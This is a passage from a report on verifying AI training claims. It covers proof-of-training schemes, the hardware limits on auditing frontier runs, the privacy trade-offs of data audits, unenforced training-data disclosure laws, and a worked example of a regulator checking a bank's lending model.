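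Other recent work tries to reduce the overhead of keeping these records. *OVIG* compares gradients and sets its tolerance from measured numerical variation. Liu and Sharma record a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, in a signed chain, and replay randomly chosen updates. To alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, a provider would have to alter many of them at once, which makes the fraud easier to detect by replay. For a model with 2 billion parameters, their system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

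Liu and Sharma mainly want to help scientists trust each other's results, so in their practical version a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine signs the records. They assume the trainer cannot forge the program's behavior or extract its code. This may be enough to discourage a researcher from exaggerating, but a state or a large company would have the resources to attack the program.

### What current chips can show about large runs

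These systems handle fine-tuning or fairly small models. In April 2026, Ansari assessed hardware for governing AI and rated proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks working prototypes. This rating now seems too harsh for fine-tuning, given AFTUNE, but it is fair for frontier models.

An enclave on a single GPU can attest to a limited job, such as one safety test. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips, and the verifier needs evidence about all of them. Nvidia's protected racks of 72 GPUs narrow this gap but do not close it. Ansari also notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but these counters were designed for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. A company could use them to support an honest report, but they would not convince a suspicious rival.

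Ansari cites an estimate that chips with tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The methods a treaty would need most are therefore the least mature. Until they exist, a state checking another's training runs would have to rely heavily on inspectors, power records and chip sales, which can show that a large run took place but not what data it used.

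### The people in the data

Checking the training data can also compromise the privacy of the people whose records it contains. A curious regulator could use ZKAUDIT's copyright audit for *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data cover only borrowers who defaulted, confirming that a person's record was included reveals that the person defaulted.

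Some methods of checking what a model was trained on can expose private information. Liu and Sharma want any verifier to be able to ask whether a given piece of data was used in training. This can show whether a developer trained on the test questions, but if a bank offered the same service for a model trained on its loan files, anyone with a copy of a file could confirm that the borrower was a customer.

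In *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning*, Li, Halimi and colleagues (2025) treat the verifier as the possible wrongdoer. They check whether a researcher prepared the data properly, for example by removing duplicates and extreme values, which is a narrower question than the regulator's. The researcher adds random noise to every value before sharing the data. The verifier trains its own models on the noisy copy, some with correct preparation and some with deliberate mistakes, and checks which ones the researcher's model most resembles. It compares the models' predictions and how much each input contributed to them.

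The average size of the noise, before any adjustment to keep values within their original range, is

(largest value − smallest value) / ε

where ε sets the level of privacy. If borrowers' incomes run from $0 to $200,000, an ε of 10 changes each by about $20,000 on average. An ε of 1 adds noise as large as the whole range, so the verifier learns very little about any one income.

The same noise makes the check less reliable. With little noise, Li and colleagues' main method could tell correct from incorrect preparation more than 80% of the time in most cases. With heavy noise, its accuracy was generally just above the 50% expected from guessing, and in one case below it. Identifying the exact mistake among 15 possibilities was harder still, with accuracy below 20% at the highest noise level.

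They also tested privacy by trying to match people's real records to the noisy data. The attack worked better as the noise decreased, and best on a set of student records. A setting that protects one dataset may therefore be too weak for another. The protection is also weaker than one would expect from ε, because the researcher applies ε to each column separately and the privacy losses add up. With the 21 columns in their diabetes data, an ε of 1 per column could amount to 21 for the whole record.

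Li and colleagues assume the researcher is honest but may have made a mistake. They acknowledge that a verifier without the real data could not detect a deliberately invented dataset. Their scheme is therefore better suited to hospitals or universities that share models in good faith than to a bank with a reason to hide something.

A trusted cluster or enclave would allow a better compromise, because it could use the exact records and add noise only to the final result. For a count of borrowers, an ε of 1 then requires noise of about one person on average, which hardly matters in a total of thousands. The number of queries would still need a limit, because each answer weakens the privacy protection.

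### Disclosure rules that nobody can check

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to describe their training data, without providing a way to check the descriptions. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, and the EU's AI Act requires a public summary for general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what such laws require and what is enforced the *enforcement gap*.

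The main comparison is with food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. In 1994, the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but nobody can reliably list a model's training data by examining the model.

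It is especially hard to show that a developer has left something out of its account of the training data. A verifier can test whether a model was trained on a particular book, but it first has to suspect that book. Even then, the result can mislead, because a model may have been trained on a text without being able to repeat it, or may reproduce a passage that was not in its training data.

Developers also have an incentive to stay silent, because an honest disclosure can help copyright owners or the people in the data to sue. Shen and colleagues put the penalty for breaking California's disclosure rule at up to $2,500 per violation, and the law does not assign any agency to enforce it. A developer with something to hide may reasonably decide that breaking the rule would cost less than complying.

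Shen and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that transparency is useful only insofar as someone can audit and enforce it, because a false public statement also gives an employee or competitor something specific to disprove. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a pomegranate drink, although a jury later found for Coca-Cola. Such cases require someone outside the company to have evidence, which is rare for training data.

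They also point out that people who want to know whether a developer used their data need to be able to ask about specific records, and that no current policy they reviewed requires developers to allow this. Such a service would also help someone prying into another person's records. A bank could offer it only to people who prove their identity, and give the regulator only totals.

### Checking the bank's declaration

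Before training, the bank would have to commit to its 200,000 loan files and fix the order in which it trains on them. It would also have to save records during training. Afterwards, the regulator would choose blocks of the training for an enclave or a trusted cluster to replay, and would compare the hash of the final weights with that of the lending model. If the bank finished a model last year without saving such records, the regulator could not check it by replay.

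The regulator would see hashes and a pass or fail result. It could misuse the process by requesting a program that looks up a borrower or, if the bank had left out the random strings, by guessing records and checking them against the hashes. With a full transcript of the kind Choi and colleagues describe, it could copy everything.

The bank has to trust whoever approves the programs, as well as the host of the cluster or the maker of the enclave. The regulator has to trust the same equipment and accept some chance that the sample missed a small addition. It also needs other evidence that the loan files are genuine, and it has to take the public model's earlier training on trust.
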